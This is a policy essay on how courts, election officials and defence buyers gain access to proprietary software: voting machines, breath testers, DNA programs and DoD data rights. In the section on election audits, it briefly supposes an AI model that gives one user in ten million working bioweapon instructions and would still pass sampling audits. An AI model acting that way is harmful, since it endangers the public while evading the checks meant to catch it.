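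By contrast, a New Jersey court in 2008 ordered the state and the manufacturer Sequoia to give two AVC Advantage voting machines and their source code to Andrew Appel of Princeton. Appel was the expert for voters and campaigners who had sued in 2004 to stop the state using the machines, which also kept no paper record of each vote. The judge ruled after some of the machines printed inconsistent totals in the presidential primary. A protective order limited who could see the code and what they could publish. Appel's team examined the machines and code for part of that summer and showed that someone could install vote-stealing software in about seven minutes by prying out one memory chip and pushing in another. The public version of their report came out that October, after a dispute over what it could contain.

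In 2010 the judge let New Jersey keep the machines but ordered better security and a new evaluation by computer security experts. Sequoia's code did not leak as a result of the case, though leaks are not always discovered. This is only one lawsuit, but it shows that a court can give an opposing party's expert full access and still control what is disclosed. Elsewhere the dispute has been over the terms of review, as in Wisconsin, where reviewers of escrowed voting software went to court over what they could say about it.

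Georgia's more recent dispute was about whether to publish security findings. In a lawsuit brought by voters, Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan examined the touchscreen machines that the state had bought from Dominion Voting Systems and found ways to compromise them. Writing for Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, his team called this the first comprehensive independent study of a widely used American voting machine in more than ten years. Judge Amy Totenberg restricted the findings because she feared that publishing them would help attackers. Fortune (2022) reported that in February 2022 she allowed them to be shared with the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA confirmed the flaws that June, and Dominion wrote a software update.

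Dominion's lawyers also hired MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, whose *Independent Technical Review* (2022) rated the attacks impractical in a real election. MITRE assessed Halderman's written findings without examining the equipment, so its opinion depends heavily on how well counties guard their machines. Georgia put off the update until after the 2024 presidential election, and in October 2026 state officials told Gibson there had been no significant software updates since 2019.

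### Published code and the new standard

The EAC adopted version 2.0 of the guidelines in 2021, with stronger rules on security and auditing. The first system to meet them, Verity Vanguard from Hart InterCivic, was certified on 7 July 2025. The EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026) listed 88 certified systems at the start of the year, of which two met version 2.0 and the rest met standards from 2002 or 2005. By October 2026, four systems met version 2.0. Each certificate covers one version of the software, so a vendor that wants to change a certified system has to notify the EAC and may have to go back to the laboratory. This rule keeps the software in use the same as the software that was tested, but it also makes vendors and counties slow to install security fixes.

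VotingWorks publishes its source code online, where anyone can read it, suggest changes or build on it. Its rivals show their code to the laboratories but do not publish it, because they worry about exposing weaknesses to attackers. VotingWorks founder Ben Adida told Votebeat that publication is safer because outsiders can point out flaws for the vendor to fix. SLI tested the system from December 2024 to June 2026. In September VotingWorks (2026) announced that its system was the first open-source one to earn federal certification. Towns in New Hampshire and counties in Mississippi use its machines.

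It is not yet clear whether publishing code leads to more flaws being found, because no competent reader has to examine it. The certificate does show that a vendor can publish its code and still pass federal testing. But VotingWorks is a poor guide to whether commercial vendors could afford to do the same. It is a charity that still relies partly on donations, and it sells machines and support, so a competitor who copies its software takes less from it than from a firm whose investors paid for the code.

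Published code also provides a new way to establish build equivalence. If compiling the source produces an identical binary every time, any programmer can rebuild the program from the public source and compare its hashes with those from the trusted build. With secret code, only the laboratory and the vendor can do that. Somebody still has to check which software is installed on the machines in polling places.

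### When people distrust the government's reasons for looking

Most arguments for inspection assume that the inspector wants to know whether the product works. In the spring of 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, asked a small Virginia security firm, Mojave Research, to examine Dominion equipment that Puerto Rico had used in its 2024 elections. President Trump had long falsely claimed that fraud cost him the 2020 election. According to Reuters reporters Landay, Banco and Stewart, his adviser Kurt Olsen was trying to prove a discredited theory that Venezuela controlled malicious code in Dominion's machines.

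Mojave had never tested election systems before. ODNI wanted it to copy the contents of a machine used in a real election, without the vendor supervising. This removed a common doubt about laboratory testing, which is whether the system examined is the same as the one in use. In about six weeks, the firm found at least a dozen serious vulnerabilities, carried out attacks using five of them, and also found disabled firewalls, reused passwords and active cellular modems, according to Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* (2026). It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses or altered votes.

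All dozen were known flaws in off-the-shelf commercial software, and fixes already existed. A code review that skips unmodified commercial components would not have caught them, however carefully the laboratory read the vendor's own code.

Mojave's contract ended in October 2025, and the firm and ODNI disagree about why. Mojave's chief executive, Jason Wareham, says that ODNI staff wanted to expand the work but that people close to the White House were unhappy that he would not say the 2020 election had been stolen. He also says that an ODNI official identified Olsen as the source of a false claim that the liberal billionaire George Soros funded the firm. ODNI says the contract ended because Mojave had finished its analysis. Wareham admits he has no direct proof that officials removed the firm because of its findings, but some documents support parts of his account. *When they didn’t find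 fraud while testing a voting machine*, an August 2026 CNN story by Lyngaas, describes a sworn declaration that Wareham sent to ODNI in September 2025 and an email the next month about a stop-work order. Three sources also told Reuters that Olsen was hostile to the firm.

The findings did little good. Mojave delivered its report in July 2025, and ODNI had still not published it when the firm's executives described it at a hacker conference in August 2026. Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion's election business in 2025, said it had never received the report. Confidentiality did not help the vendor, which could not fix or rebut findings it had not seen. By contrast, Halderman's findings in Georgia had gone to an agency that worked with both him and Dominion, which led to a software update.

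*Trump officials asked CISA to secretly hack a voting machine* (Collins, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the officials had wanted CISA to keep any vulnerabilities it found secret. The advocacy group Free Speech For People (2026) found that court filings by Olsen had relied on people who admitted possessing voting software, allegedly taken from election offices in several states after 2020. If that is right, people were able to copy the software without permission even though secrecy had kept it from a candidate in Florida who had a lawyer.

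A vendor facing a government like this has a better reason to resist inspection than the fear that its software will be copied. Fixed rules can help. An inspector who must give the vendor the findings, and publish a summary by a set date whatever the result, has less room to suppress an inconvenient answer or hint at a convenient one. Mojave's staff reported what they found despite pressure to find something else, but an inspection system should not have to depend on its staff resisting such pressure.

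### Checking the count instead of the code

Election officials can make most of these disputes matter less by using voting systems that are "software-independent", meaning that an undetected fault in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. Ronald Rivest of MIT and John Wack of the National Institute of Standards and Technology proposed this requirement in 2006, and version 2.0 of the guidelines includes it. Officials usually meet it with paper ballots that voters have checked and an audit that compares a random sample of the paper with the machine's count.

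The statistician Philip Stark developed the risk-limiting audit. In one kind, the scanner keeps a record of how it read each ballot. Auditors check that the records add up to the announced total, then draw ballots at random and compare each with its record. Suppose the records show that Smith beat Jones by one percentage point. If Jones really won, errors must have shifted the margin by at least that much. One misread ballot can shift it by at most two votes, by turning a vote for Jones into one for Smith, so at least one record in 200 must be wrong. The chance of drawing 598 ballots and finding no error would then be at most 0.995^598, or just under 5 per cent. If the auditors do find errors, they draw more ballots, and they may end up counting every ballot by hand.

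The number of ballots auditors must sample depends on the margin and hardly at all on how many people voted. It rises quickly as the margin narrows if the scanner keeps no record of individual ballots and auditors have to infer the result from the paper alone. In that case they need about 600 ballots on average to confirm a ten-point lead, but about 60,000 to confirm a one-point lead.

An audit can also catch faults triggered by rare inputs that testing misses, because it samples the ballots people cast. A planted fault that never operates does not harm the election, but one that changed the winner must have left errors in a known minimum share of the ballots. Auditors can find those errors without seeing the source code or knowing whether the machine ran the certified version. Kooyman (2026), in *Election integrity requires free software*, reads the guidelines' demand for auditable elections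 as a call for published code. Audits weigh against that interpretation, because they let people trust the result without reading the code.

Audits depend on a paper record, and Louisiana still votes statewide on machines that don't produce one. Roughly 23 per cent of registered voters live where everyone who votes in person uses a touchscreen that prints the ballot, and Gibson cites studies showing that voters often miss mistakes on the printout. An audit of those ballots can confirm that the scanner counted what was printed, but not that the printout matched the voter's choices.

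Audits also miss harms that don't affect the vote total. In 2026 Max Springer of Princeton used public records and about $20 of AI credits to work out the order in which people had cast nearly all the in-person ballots in the Georgia counties he studied. He then used one more public record to match 2,200 votes to named voters. A software flaw that researchers had reported in 2022 made this possible. Even a perfect audit of the count would not have revealed the flaw, because finding it required studying how the software numbered its records.

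Some uses of AI can also be checked without access to the model. When a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small, separate program can check each step. An agency that uses a model to decide benefit claims could have caseworkers decide a random sample again from the same files. As with ballots, the sample would come from real cases, and the agency could use it to estimate the error rate.

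The comparison with election audits fails where no independent record of the right answer exists, as with a forecast or strategic advice. It fails more seriously where a single output can cause the harm. An election audit can ignore a few misread ballots because they do not change the winner, and officials can finish it before the winner takes office. A model that gives one person in ten million working instructions for a biological weapon would pass almost any audit of its ordinary answers, and the harm could occur before anyone drew the sample. For such risks, the certifier must again assess what the system could do, and counting past results cannot determine that.

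## Breath-test machines: source code in criminal courts

Election auditors can recount paper ballots, but a breath-test machine does not keep the breath sample, so nobody can test it again. In nearly every American state, driving with a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 per cent or more is a crime even if the driver seemed sober, so the machine's printed result can decide the case.

State officials choose the machine and the police maintain it, but the manufacturer writes the software and usually keeps the source code. A defendant can cross-examine the officer who ran the test, but on modern machines the officer mostly follows prompts on a screen and cannot explain how the machine calculated the result. In the 2000s, defence lawyers in several states began asking for the code. Prosecutors often replied that they did not have it, and manufacturers said it was a trade secret.

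### The Alcotest in New Jersey

New Jersey chose the Alcotest 7110, from Draeger Safety Diagnostics, because it could no longer get parts for its old testers. Writing for the state's Supreme Court in *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al*, Hoens (2008) explained how the machine works. It shines infrared light through the breath to measure how much the alcohol absorbs, and passes a small sample to a fuel cell, where alcohol produces an electric current. The driver blows twice, which gives four readings. If they differ by more than a set tolerance, the driver blows a third time. The machine reports the lowest acceptable reading, truncated to two decimal places.

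Twenty drivers challenged the machine, and the New Jersey Supreme Court appointed a retired judge, Michael Patrick King, to hold hearings. King proposed a protective order so that the defendants' experts could examine the code, and invited Draeger to join the case, but Draeger declined. *The Untestable Drunk Driving Test*, a Seton Hall University report by Denbeaux, Kahl and colleagues, describes the terms Draeger did offer. Reviewers would have had to sign Draeger's own confidentiality agreement, travel to its office in Durango, Colorado, and read the code with a company representative in the room, without copying or recording anything. Neither the defendants nor the state accepted. The state could not examine the software on its own either, because its purchase contract forbade reverse engineering.

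King therefore heard four months of evidence without the code, and in February 2007 he found the Alcotest generally reliable. Draeger asked to join the case only after that finding, and the Supreme Court took the opportunity to order a review of the software. The judges saw considerable force in the argument that the code need not be disclosed if the machine measures known samples correctly, but they thought the defendants' constitutional rights justified examining it. The two sides could not agree on a single independent firm to do the review, as the judges wanted, so each hired its own.

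Draeger hired SysTest Labs, a Colorado firm that also tested voting machines and whose successor, SLI Compliance, later examined VotingWorks' system. SysTest found that 81 modules exceeded the usual recommended maximum of ten independent paths, and that three had more than a hundred. It criticised the style of the code but concluded that the machine would produce consistent results if operators followed the guidelines. Base One Technologies, working for the defendants, reported 24 major defects and recommended that the state stop using the Alcotest.

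News of Base One's findings travelled under headlines such as Webster (2009), in *Secret Breathalyzer Source Code Has 19,400 Errors*. That number is much less alarming than it sounds. It came from an automated checker that flags suspicious lines, and many such warnings concern style or habits that never affect a result. The court reached the same view of most of Base One's complaints. After ten more days of testimony, four features of the code remained in serious dispute:

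| Feature | How it came to light | Could it produce a wrong result? | What the court ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory error after a third breath | Draeger's own reviewer found it | Yes | Correct the code and recalculate past results |
| Upward adjustment for ageing fuel cells | Draeger's programmer mentioned it in testimony | No, in the court's view | Recalibrate every six months instead of every year |
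| Shutdown on catastrophic errors switched off | Source code review | No evidence that it had | Switch it back on |
| Extra weight for the end of the breath | Source code review | No, in the court's view | Nothing |

The memory error was a buffer overflow, meaning the program wrote more data into a block of memory than the block could hold. Three breaths give six readings, but the programmer had reserved space for four, so the program corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. Suppose the first breath gives readings far below the others and the machine disregards it. The second gives 0.082 by infrared and 0.079 by fuel cell, and the third gives 0.084 and 0.083. The machine should report 0.079 as 0.07, which is below the legal limit. With the error, it skips that reading and reports the next lowest, 0.082, as 0.08, which is enough to convict.

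Black-box testing had missed this, probably because laboratories test breath machines with solutions of known strength, which give such steady readings that the machine rarely requires a third sample. Police officers need one far more often. The court estimated that without New Jersey's change to the tolerance, as many as one driver in twenty might have needed a third breath. The printout listed all six readings correctly, so the court could order the state to recalculate the affected results with a worksheet instead of discarding them.

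Neither of the two firms that read the program noticed the fuel-cell adjustment. As a fuel cell ages it reacts more slowly, and the machine stops measuring before the reaction has finished, so the reading comes out low. When the machine detects this during a control test, the software raises the fuel-cell reading by up to a quarter of the gap between it and the infrared reading. If infrared gives 0.088 and the fuel cell 0.080, the adjusted figure could be as high as 0.082. The court learned of the adjustment only near the end of testimony by Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer responsible for the code.

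The defendants objected that Draeger had marketed the Alcotest as taking two independent measurements. The court agreed that the adjustment undercut this marketing, but it was satisfied that the software was not secretly raising results. Fuel-cell readings were often higher than infrared ones, which would not happen if the software always raised the fuel-cell reading to match the infrared one. This evidence addresses the concern about inflated results better than it addresses the complaint by Denbeaux and colleagues that the measurements are not independent. Another substance on the breath might affect the infrared reading but not the fuel-cell reading. The gap between the two readings is supposed to reveal this, and the adjustment makes the gap smaller.

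The weighting of the readings is easier to defend. The software takes a reading every quarter of a second and averages each new reading with the running result. The last reading therefore counts for half, the one before it for a quarter, and so on, so the final second gets about 94 per cent of the weight. Air from deep in the lungs comes out last and best reflects the alcohol in the blood.

In March 2008 the court accepted the Alcotest with conditions. Besides the repairs, it ordered the state to lock the software so that only Draeger could change it, print the version number on every report, and give the public detailed notice of changes. Draeger had to offer training to defence lawyers at a reasonable price. The court also rejected the state's tolerance, which allowed readings to differ by twice as much as the court thought scientifically sound, and told prosecutors to recheck past results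 against the stricter limit. The state had chosen the wider tolerance itself, so the problem could be found without reading the source code.

These conditions only partly address build equivalence. A version number on a printout helps a lawyer tell which software a machine is supposed to contain, but the software itself prints that number. The court also declined to appoint an independent firm to review later versions. In 2013, according to Claims Journal's *New Jersey High Court Upholds Reliability of Alcotest* (2013), lawyers for the drivers told the court that the state had never made the software changes the court had ordered, but the court still upheld the test.

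Scientists outside the case had no access. Nicholas Snow, an analytical chemist at Seton Hall and co-author of the report, tried to buy an Alcotest for his laboratory in 2008, and Draeger told him its policy was not to supply one.

### Minnesota and Florida

In New Jersey, the Supreme Court ordered the review before anybody had shown that the code contained a fault. Minnesota's Supreme Court required a defendant to first make a plausible showing that the code would be material and favourable to his defence. In *State v. Underdahl* (2009), it applied this test to two drivers who had requested the source code of the state's breath-test machine, the Intoxilyzer 5000EN, made by the Kentucky company CMI. Dale Underdahl had offered only argument, and Justice Meyer held that the trial judge had been wrong to order disclosure for him. The court ruled for Timothy Brunner, who had submitted exhibits.

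Brunner had not seen the Intoxilyzer's code, so he relied on evidence about other machines. According to The Legal Examiner, the court cited written testimony on how reading source code reveals defects by David Wagner, the Berkeley computer scientist who helped lead California's voting machine review. Brunner also submitted an analysis of the Alcotest from New Jersey. The standard is more generous than the one that defeated Christine Jennings in Florida, and it lets defendants use a review published in one state to ask for their own in another.

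*Intoxilyzers* recounts the prosecution's other objection, that it did not possess the code or own all of it. eDiscovery Law's *State v. Underdahl* notes that the trial judges still found the code within the state's control, because the state's request for bids had claimed ownership of copyrighted material that the supplier developed.

Minnesota had control of the code on paper, but no one had obtained it, and in 2008 the state sued CMI in federal court to enforce its rights. Under a 2009 settlement, defence experts could read a printed copy or study the electronic version at CMI's headquarters in Kentucky, subject to confidentiality. These terms resemble the ones Draeger offered in Durango, but a federal court backed them, and the experts used them.

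By then requests for the code had become standard in Minnesota's drink-driving cases, according to the 2012 ruling on FindLaw. The courts gathered thousands of cases before a single judge, who heard experts from both sides and found the machine's alcohol measurements reliable. He made an exception for some "deficient sample" messages, which are meant to show that a driver has not blown hard or long enough. One version of the software could display the message even when the driver had given an adequate breath. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2012, so prosecutors who wanted to rely on such a message needed other evidence that the driver had failed to provide a sample.

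The exception mattered because refusing a breath test is a crime in Minnesota, and a driver who does not blow properly can be charged with it. As with the New Jersey error, the main measurement held up under review, but the machine mishandled an unusual kind of test that a laboratory's steady stream of known samples would seldom reproduce.

In Florida, CMI refused to disclose its source code. County judges in Seminole County began excluding breath results in 2005 because defendants could not examine the code. An appeals court in Miami disagreed in *State v. Bastos* (2008), holding that the use of a device in a criminal case does not by itself entitle the defendant to its source code. Judges in Sarasota and Manatee counties ordered CMI to produce the code for a newer model and imposed daily fines that eventually reached a nominal total of more than a million dollars.

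CMI won on procedural grounds, not on trade secrecy. The company and its code were in Kentucky, and it was not a party to the prosecutions. In *Ulloa v. CMI* (2013), the Florida Supreme Court held that a defendant could not obtain documents from another state just by serving a subpoena on the company's agent in Florida. He had to use an interstate procedure that involves a judge in the state where the documents are. That is a lot of legal work for someone facing a first drink-driving charge, who might also be unable to afford an expert to read the code.

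Florida could have avoided most of this by insisting on access to the source code when it bought the machines. Denbeaux and colleagues list Florida, New York, Connecticut and Georgia among the states with contracts as restrictive as New Jersey's. When they wrote, Minnesota was the only state they knew of that had obtained the source code for any breath tester.

### Faults outside the code

The worst known failure of breath testing in New Jersey came from calibration. The state police officer responsible for checking some of the machines was accused of not measuring a test solution with an independently certified thermometer. Skipping that step would make the results unreliable even if the Alcotest's source code had no errors. The results of some 20,000 people came into question, according to Justia's *New Jersey v. Cassidy*, and in 2018 the state's Supreme Court ruled such results inadmissible.

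Defendants in Massachusetts also obtained the source code, in their case for the Alcotest 9510, the successor to the 7110. Dolan Zimmerman (2018), a law firm that defends drivers, says the defendants' expert found that the machine could give inflated results even when properly calibrated, partly because the software failed to correct for an ageing fuel cell. The complaint in New Jersey had been that the 7110's software did correct for one. After also hearing Draeger's witnesses, the judge in *Commonwealth v. Ananias* rejected the criticisms of the code and found the machine reliable if calibrated correctly. But the state laboratory could not show that it had calibrated its machines properly during a period of more than two years, so the judge excluded results from that period. The laboratory was later found to have withheld records of machines that had failed calibration.

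Defendants in both states gained more from maintenance records than from source code, partly because thousands of people's results depended on the same few technicians, and partly because a judge can follow a missing thermometer reading more easily than a dispute about global variables. Ireland's High Court has strengthened the right to inspect individual machines. In August 2026, it found no error in a ruling that defendants may apply for a full inspection of the Evidenser breath testers in police stations, according to The Irish Times' *Drink-driving defendants’ right to question breathalyser evidence upheld* (2026).

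New Jersey had to examine a new machine when Draeger stopped making the 7110 and the state moved to the 9510. In May 2023 the state Supreme Court appointed another judge to do so, and its order in *State of New Jersey v. Colleen A. Cunningham* (2023) halted prosecutions that depended entirely on the 9510. The defendant withdrew her challenge before the inquiry reached a ruling. Blee (2025), in *Supreme Court Lifts Limited Stay of DWI Matters*, announced that the court had dismissed the case and that prosecutions could resume. Hilton (2026), in *NJ Attorney General Memo to Prosecutors*, gave prosecutors interim guidance on what to hand over in cases involving the 9510. The state has no decision on the 9510 equivalent to the one it reached on the 7110 after years of review, because the inquiry depended on a single defendant's willingness to continue.

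### DNA software

Breath-test machines can be checked against a solution of known alcohol strength. When a sample from a weapon or a piece of clothing contains DNA from several people, probabilistic genotyping software estimates how much more likely the mixture would be if the suspect had contributed to it than if he had not. This ratio is harder to check because no instrument can measure the correct value from the sample.

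Corey Pickett was charged over a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Conventional analysis of DNA from a gun and a ski mask had been inconclusive, so prosecutors turned to TrueAllele, a program from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics. Its results linked him to the evidence. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code so an expert could examine it before the judge decided whether to admit the results.

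Cybergenetics offered to let the expert read the code on a computer under the company's control and take handwritten notes. The expert would have to accept liability of a million dollars if secret material leaked, even through carelessness. The company estimated that reading TrueAllele's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years, or 17,000 working hours. But that estimate undermines the company's own offer as much as the defendant's request, because nobody can usefully review a program of that size by reading it and taking handwritten notes. An expert who can search the code, run it and vary its inputs does not have to read every line, and could concentrate on the parts that affect the result in this case.

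The trial judge refused access. In February 2021 the appeals court reversed him and told him to make Cybergenetics produce the code under a protective order. It said courts should weigh whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how well an order could protect the company's property, and anything particular to the case. Criminal Legal News reports that the appeals court wanted the order to have "teeth" and listed contempt of court and professional discipline among the penalties for a leak.

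Courts in other states had mostly refused requests for source code. The New Jersey court found that many had relied on a remark in a Pennsylvania case that scientists can validate a program without seeing its source code. Later courts had cited one another's agreement with that remark, and the New Jersey court called the result a "house of cards". It also pointed to errors in two comparable programs. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes Judge Fasciale's conclusion that such software "is not immune from error".

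One of the two was the Forensic Statistical Tool, which New York City's medical examiner had developed. When a federal judge gave a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, access to its code in 2016, he found a function that dropped some of the data from the calculation without notifying the user. The laboratory had added it after a state commission approved the program. The published validation study did not describe it, so anyone who relied on that study was trusting a version no longer in use. The laboratory said the effect on results was small. Even if it was, a certifier ought to know about such a discrepancy.

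The other program was STRmix, in which users in Australia had discovered an error that affected the results of about 60 cases. Its developers objected to how the briefs in Pickett's case had described it, and published a list of corrections two weeks after the judgment (STRmix 2021). They fairly pointed out that a vendor can find and announce its own mistakes, but this would be a stronger argument for secrecy if vendors could be relied on to do so.

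*Pickett* did not decide whether TrueAllele is reliable, and it has not made disclosure automatic in New Jersey. According to Appellate Law NJ's summary of a 2026 facial recognition case, the state's Supreme Court let the defendant learn which tools the police had used and how, but held that it was too soon to order disclosure of the source code because the trial court needed a fuller record.

### Whether trade secrets should count at all

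*Pickett* treats the company's secret as an interest to weigh against the defendant's need. In *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018), the law professor Rebecca Wexler argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege at all. A privilege lets its holder withhold relevant evidence altogether. Wexler traces the arrival of trade secret privilege in criminal cases largely to a 2015 California ruling, *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)*, which denied a murder defendant access to TrueAllele's source code.

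Her argument starts from existing rules. Courts can already refuse requests that are irrelevant or unduly burdensome, so a privilege makes a difference only when a request is neither. A protective order can keep the secret from leaking. Direct competitors examine each other's source code under such orders in patent lawsuits, and a defendant accused of drink-driving is much less likely to use the code to compete with the vendor. If a vendor claims more secrecy than it needs, the harm falls on a defendant who may be innocent.

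Vendors reply that the code is unnecessary because independent laboratories can test a program on samples from known contributors and publish the error rates. They argue that these rates are better evidence of the program's accuracy than an expert's opinion of its programming style. Vendors also fear leaks, and say that defence lawyers sometimes request code in the hope that the company will refuse and the prosecution will drop the evidence.

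The first of these replies is partly right. The code reviews in New Jersey and Minnesota did not overturn the testing laboratories' main conclusion, and nobody found a program that had been written to convict the innocent. But testing had not found the third-breath error or the false "deficient sample" messages, and no certifier had told New York's defendants about the function that dropped data. Validation shows how often a program is right on the samples chosen for testing, but a defendant wants to know whether it was right on his own sample, which may be one of the exceptions.

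I would give the vendors' fears of a leak less weight in a case like *Chun* than in a case about a newly developed product.

DUI Central's *Breathalyzer Software Revealed* quotes Base One as writing that the Alcotest's code consisted mostly of general algorithms and was "not really unique or proprietary". Base One worked for the defendants, so its opinion deserves somewhat less weight. Still, New Jersey's Supreme Court described the machine's main algorithms in a public judgment in 2008, and the state later bought Draeger's next model.

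Protective orders can also restrict too much. Two software consultants examined the Alcotest 9510's code for a drink-driving case in Washington State and wrote a preliminary report on errors that could inflate results. When the report circulated, Draeger sent them a cease-and-desist letter. Techdirt's *Researchers Find Breathalyzers To Be Just More Faulty Cop Tech* reports that the consultants had not distributed any source code. An order can protect the code and still let experts publish their findings, as the New Jersey court's order did for Andrew Appel's voting machine report. Such an order gives the vendor most of what it can fairly ask for.

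### The proposed federal rule

The federal judiciary has proposed a rule of evidence, Rule 707, for machine output offered in place of an expert's opinion. A judge could admit such output without an expert witness only if it met the standard for expert testimony in Rule 702. The party offering it would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the machine had applied those methods reliably to the case. The draft exempts the output of "simple scientific instruments".

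The judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took public comments until 16 February 2026. Any version that the judiciary's committees approve must still go to the Supreme Court and then to Congress, which can block it. On the usual timetable, it could not take effect before December 2027.

Rule 707 would not give a defendant the right to see source code. A prosecutor could try to satisfy it with validation studies, and the parties would again argue over whether those were enough. The rule would bind only federal courts, and state courts hear most drink-driving cases, although many states model their rules on the federal ones. Its main effect would be to shift the burden to the party that relies on the machine. Brunner had to collect exhibits about other people's machines before a court would let him examine the one that had tested him. Under a rule like this, the prosecution would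 first have to show that its machine was reliable.

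## Defence purchasing: what the government may do with software it pays for

Florida's judges spent years trying to obtain source code that the state could have asked for when it bought its breath-test machines. A regulator needs a law that lets it demand a company's secrets, but a buyer can make access a condition of the purchase, and the vendor can decline the sale. The US Department of Defense (DoD), which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, has very detailed rules for such terms. They set its data rights, meaning its contractual rights to use, change and share the software and technical data it buys.

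The Department has less freedom than an ordinary buyer. A chapter of the U.S. Code, *Proprietary Contractor Data and Rights in Technical Data*, bars it, with a few exceptions, from making a company give up rights in privately funded technical data as a condition of bidding on or winning a contract. Officials can still ask for more rights and offer to pay for them. Their bargaining position is strongest before they choose a supplier, while several companies are still competing.

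### Who paid for the development

Technical data means recorded technical information, such as drawings and repair manuals. Software comes under parallel rules in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department's purchasing rulebook. Both sets of rules begin by asking who paid for the development. DFARS's *Rights in Other Than Commercial Computer Software* (2025) sorts software like this:

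| Who paid | The government's rights | Who outside government may work with the code |
|---|---|---|
| The government alone | Unlimited rights | Anyone, for any purpose |
| The government and the company | Government-purpose rights for five years, unless the parties agree another period, then unlimited rights | Anyone doing government work, under a non-disclosure agreement |
| The company alone | Restricted rights | Certain support and repair contractors, for listed tasks |

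Limited rights are the equivalent of restricted rights for privately funded technical data. The company can stop the government from sharing the data outside the government, except for emergency repairs and a few other purposes. It can't withhold rights in data that the military needs for operation, maintenance, installation or training, but that exception doesn't cover detailed manufacturing or process data. The software clause gives the government unlimited rights in any manuals it orders, but has no similar exception for source code.

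Restricted rights are useful to a certifier. The government may run the program on one computer at a time and modify it. It may also show the program to an outside firm that advises on oversight, as long as the firm has no ties to the vendor or its direct competitors on that project. The vendor can require the firm to sign a non-disclosure agreement directly with it. But the clause limits reverse engineering by such firms, which is a serious obstacle if the government holds only the binary.

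A right to use source code is also of little use to a department that never ordered a copy. The statute calls for contracts to specify which technical data, "if any", the company must deliver. For at least six years after the last delivery, officials can still demand data they forgot to order, provided that the company generated it under the contract, they need it to maintain or upgrade a weapon, and federal money helped to develop the item. The department pays only for converting and delivering the data.

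Under the funding test, development counts as private if the company charged it to overhead. Congress required this treatment for companies' independent research. Defence contractors normally recover much of their overhead through the prices of government contracts, so the public can help pay for a component that counts as wholly privately funded.

### Listing, marking and challenging

A company that wants to restrict the government's use of its software must list each item in an attachment to the contract, with the reason for the restriction and the category of rights. It must then mark the software with one of a few approved legends. If it delivers software without a marking, the government is presumed to have unlimited rights. The company has six months to ask to add the missing legend and must show that it was left off by accident.

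The company also has to keep records that justify each marking. A contracting officer, the official who signs for the government, can ask for these records and formally challenge the marking. If the dispute is over who funded software in a major weapon system, the officer must uphold the challenge unless the company proves that it funded all of it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). The government may strike out an unjustified marking at the company's expense. A January 2025 rule extended the period for challenges from three years to six, according to PolicyRisk's *Pentagon Takes Only 13 Years to Implement 2012 Law*.

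The state AI bills that Hattingh criticised had no such challenge procedure. But a challenge tests only who paid for the software. Under DFARS, an official may not even ask a company to explain a restriction just because the government needs more rights. An officer who has reason to worry about a program's safety, but no reason to doubt the company's claim about who funded it, has to negotiate for more rights.

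The government generally takes commercial software under the vendor's customary licence. This means software with non-governmental uses that a company has sold, licensed or offered to the public, including versions that need only minor changes for the military. According to SamSearch, a contracting information site, the matching civilian rule applies the licence unless it conflicts with federal law or fails to meet the government's needs, and officials may negotiate for greater rights. The challenge procedures do not apply to commercial software, an exclusion that DoD described in a 2020 notice as long-standing policy.

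On 1 February 2026 the Department replaced this whole part of the rulebook with a "class deviation", an order that applies until officials formally rewrite the regulations. *Restructured, Streamlined, Ready*, a webinar on the change, describes it as consolidation, plainer language and more flexibility for buyers. The funding test for technical data is set by statute, so the Department cannot waive it by itself. The software categories depend more on regulation and would be easier to change.

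### A worked example

Suppose the Army signs a contract on 1 March 2026 for a scouting drone. The drone's control program has a route planner, a radio module and an AI model that summarises what the drone sees. The Army orders the source code of the first two and wants an independent laboratory to check the whole program for hidden commands.

The route planner cost $4 million, half charged directly to the contract and half paid by the company. That is mixed funding, so the Army has government-purpose rights, as it would if the public share had been only 5 per cent. Once the laboratory signs a non-disclosure agreement, it can read the code, run its own tools on it and rewrite parts of it. The Army's rights become unlimited on 1 March 2031.

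The company could have arranged its accounts differently. The Code of Federal Regulations applies the funding test to the smallest part of a program that officials can practicably separate, such as a single subroutine. If public money paid for all of the map display and private money for all of the route-finding algorithm, the total public share would still be half, but the Army would have unlimited rights in the display and only restricted rights in the algorithm. A company therefore has reason to spend its own money on the part it most wants to keep control of.

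The company wrote the radio module years earlier with $3 million of its own money, so it lists the module, marks it and grants the government restricted rights. If it qualifies as an oversight contractor, the laboratory can still examine the code, but the Army can't give the code to a rival radio maker to get a cheaper version.

A supplier trained the AI model with private money and sells access to the public, so the Army gets it under the supplier's commercial licence. The Army might get only a connection to the supplier's servers, with no weights to give a laboratory and no standard right to inspect the model's internals. It would have to negotiate for anything more. Of the three, the AI model's behaviour is the hardest to predict, and the Army has the least access to it.

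Retraining the model at the Army's expense might change that, because a heavily modified version may no longer count as commercial, and the funding test would then apply again. But the regulation's definition of software includes source code, algorithms and formulae and excludes databases, and lawyers could argue about which of these a file of weights resembles. A contract that names the weights would avoid the dispute.

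### The F-35

Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop the F-35 fighter in 2001, when the Pentagon favoured having manufacturers maintain the weapons they made. The government did not buy all the technical data it would need to maintain the jet itself. Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, said in 2023 that this approach had created a perpetual monopoly.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, described the consequences in September 2023. Only about 55 per cent of the fleet was fit to fly at least one of its missions that March, against targets of 85 to 90 per cent. More than 10,000 parts were waiting for repair, partly because the military's own repair depots were years behind schedule. Squadron mechanics said that their technical data lacked the detail needed to diagnose and fix faults, so they relied on the contractors' staff. After years of flying the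 aircraft, the Department still had not worked out which data it needed or what they would cost, and GAO recommended that it do so.

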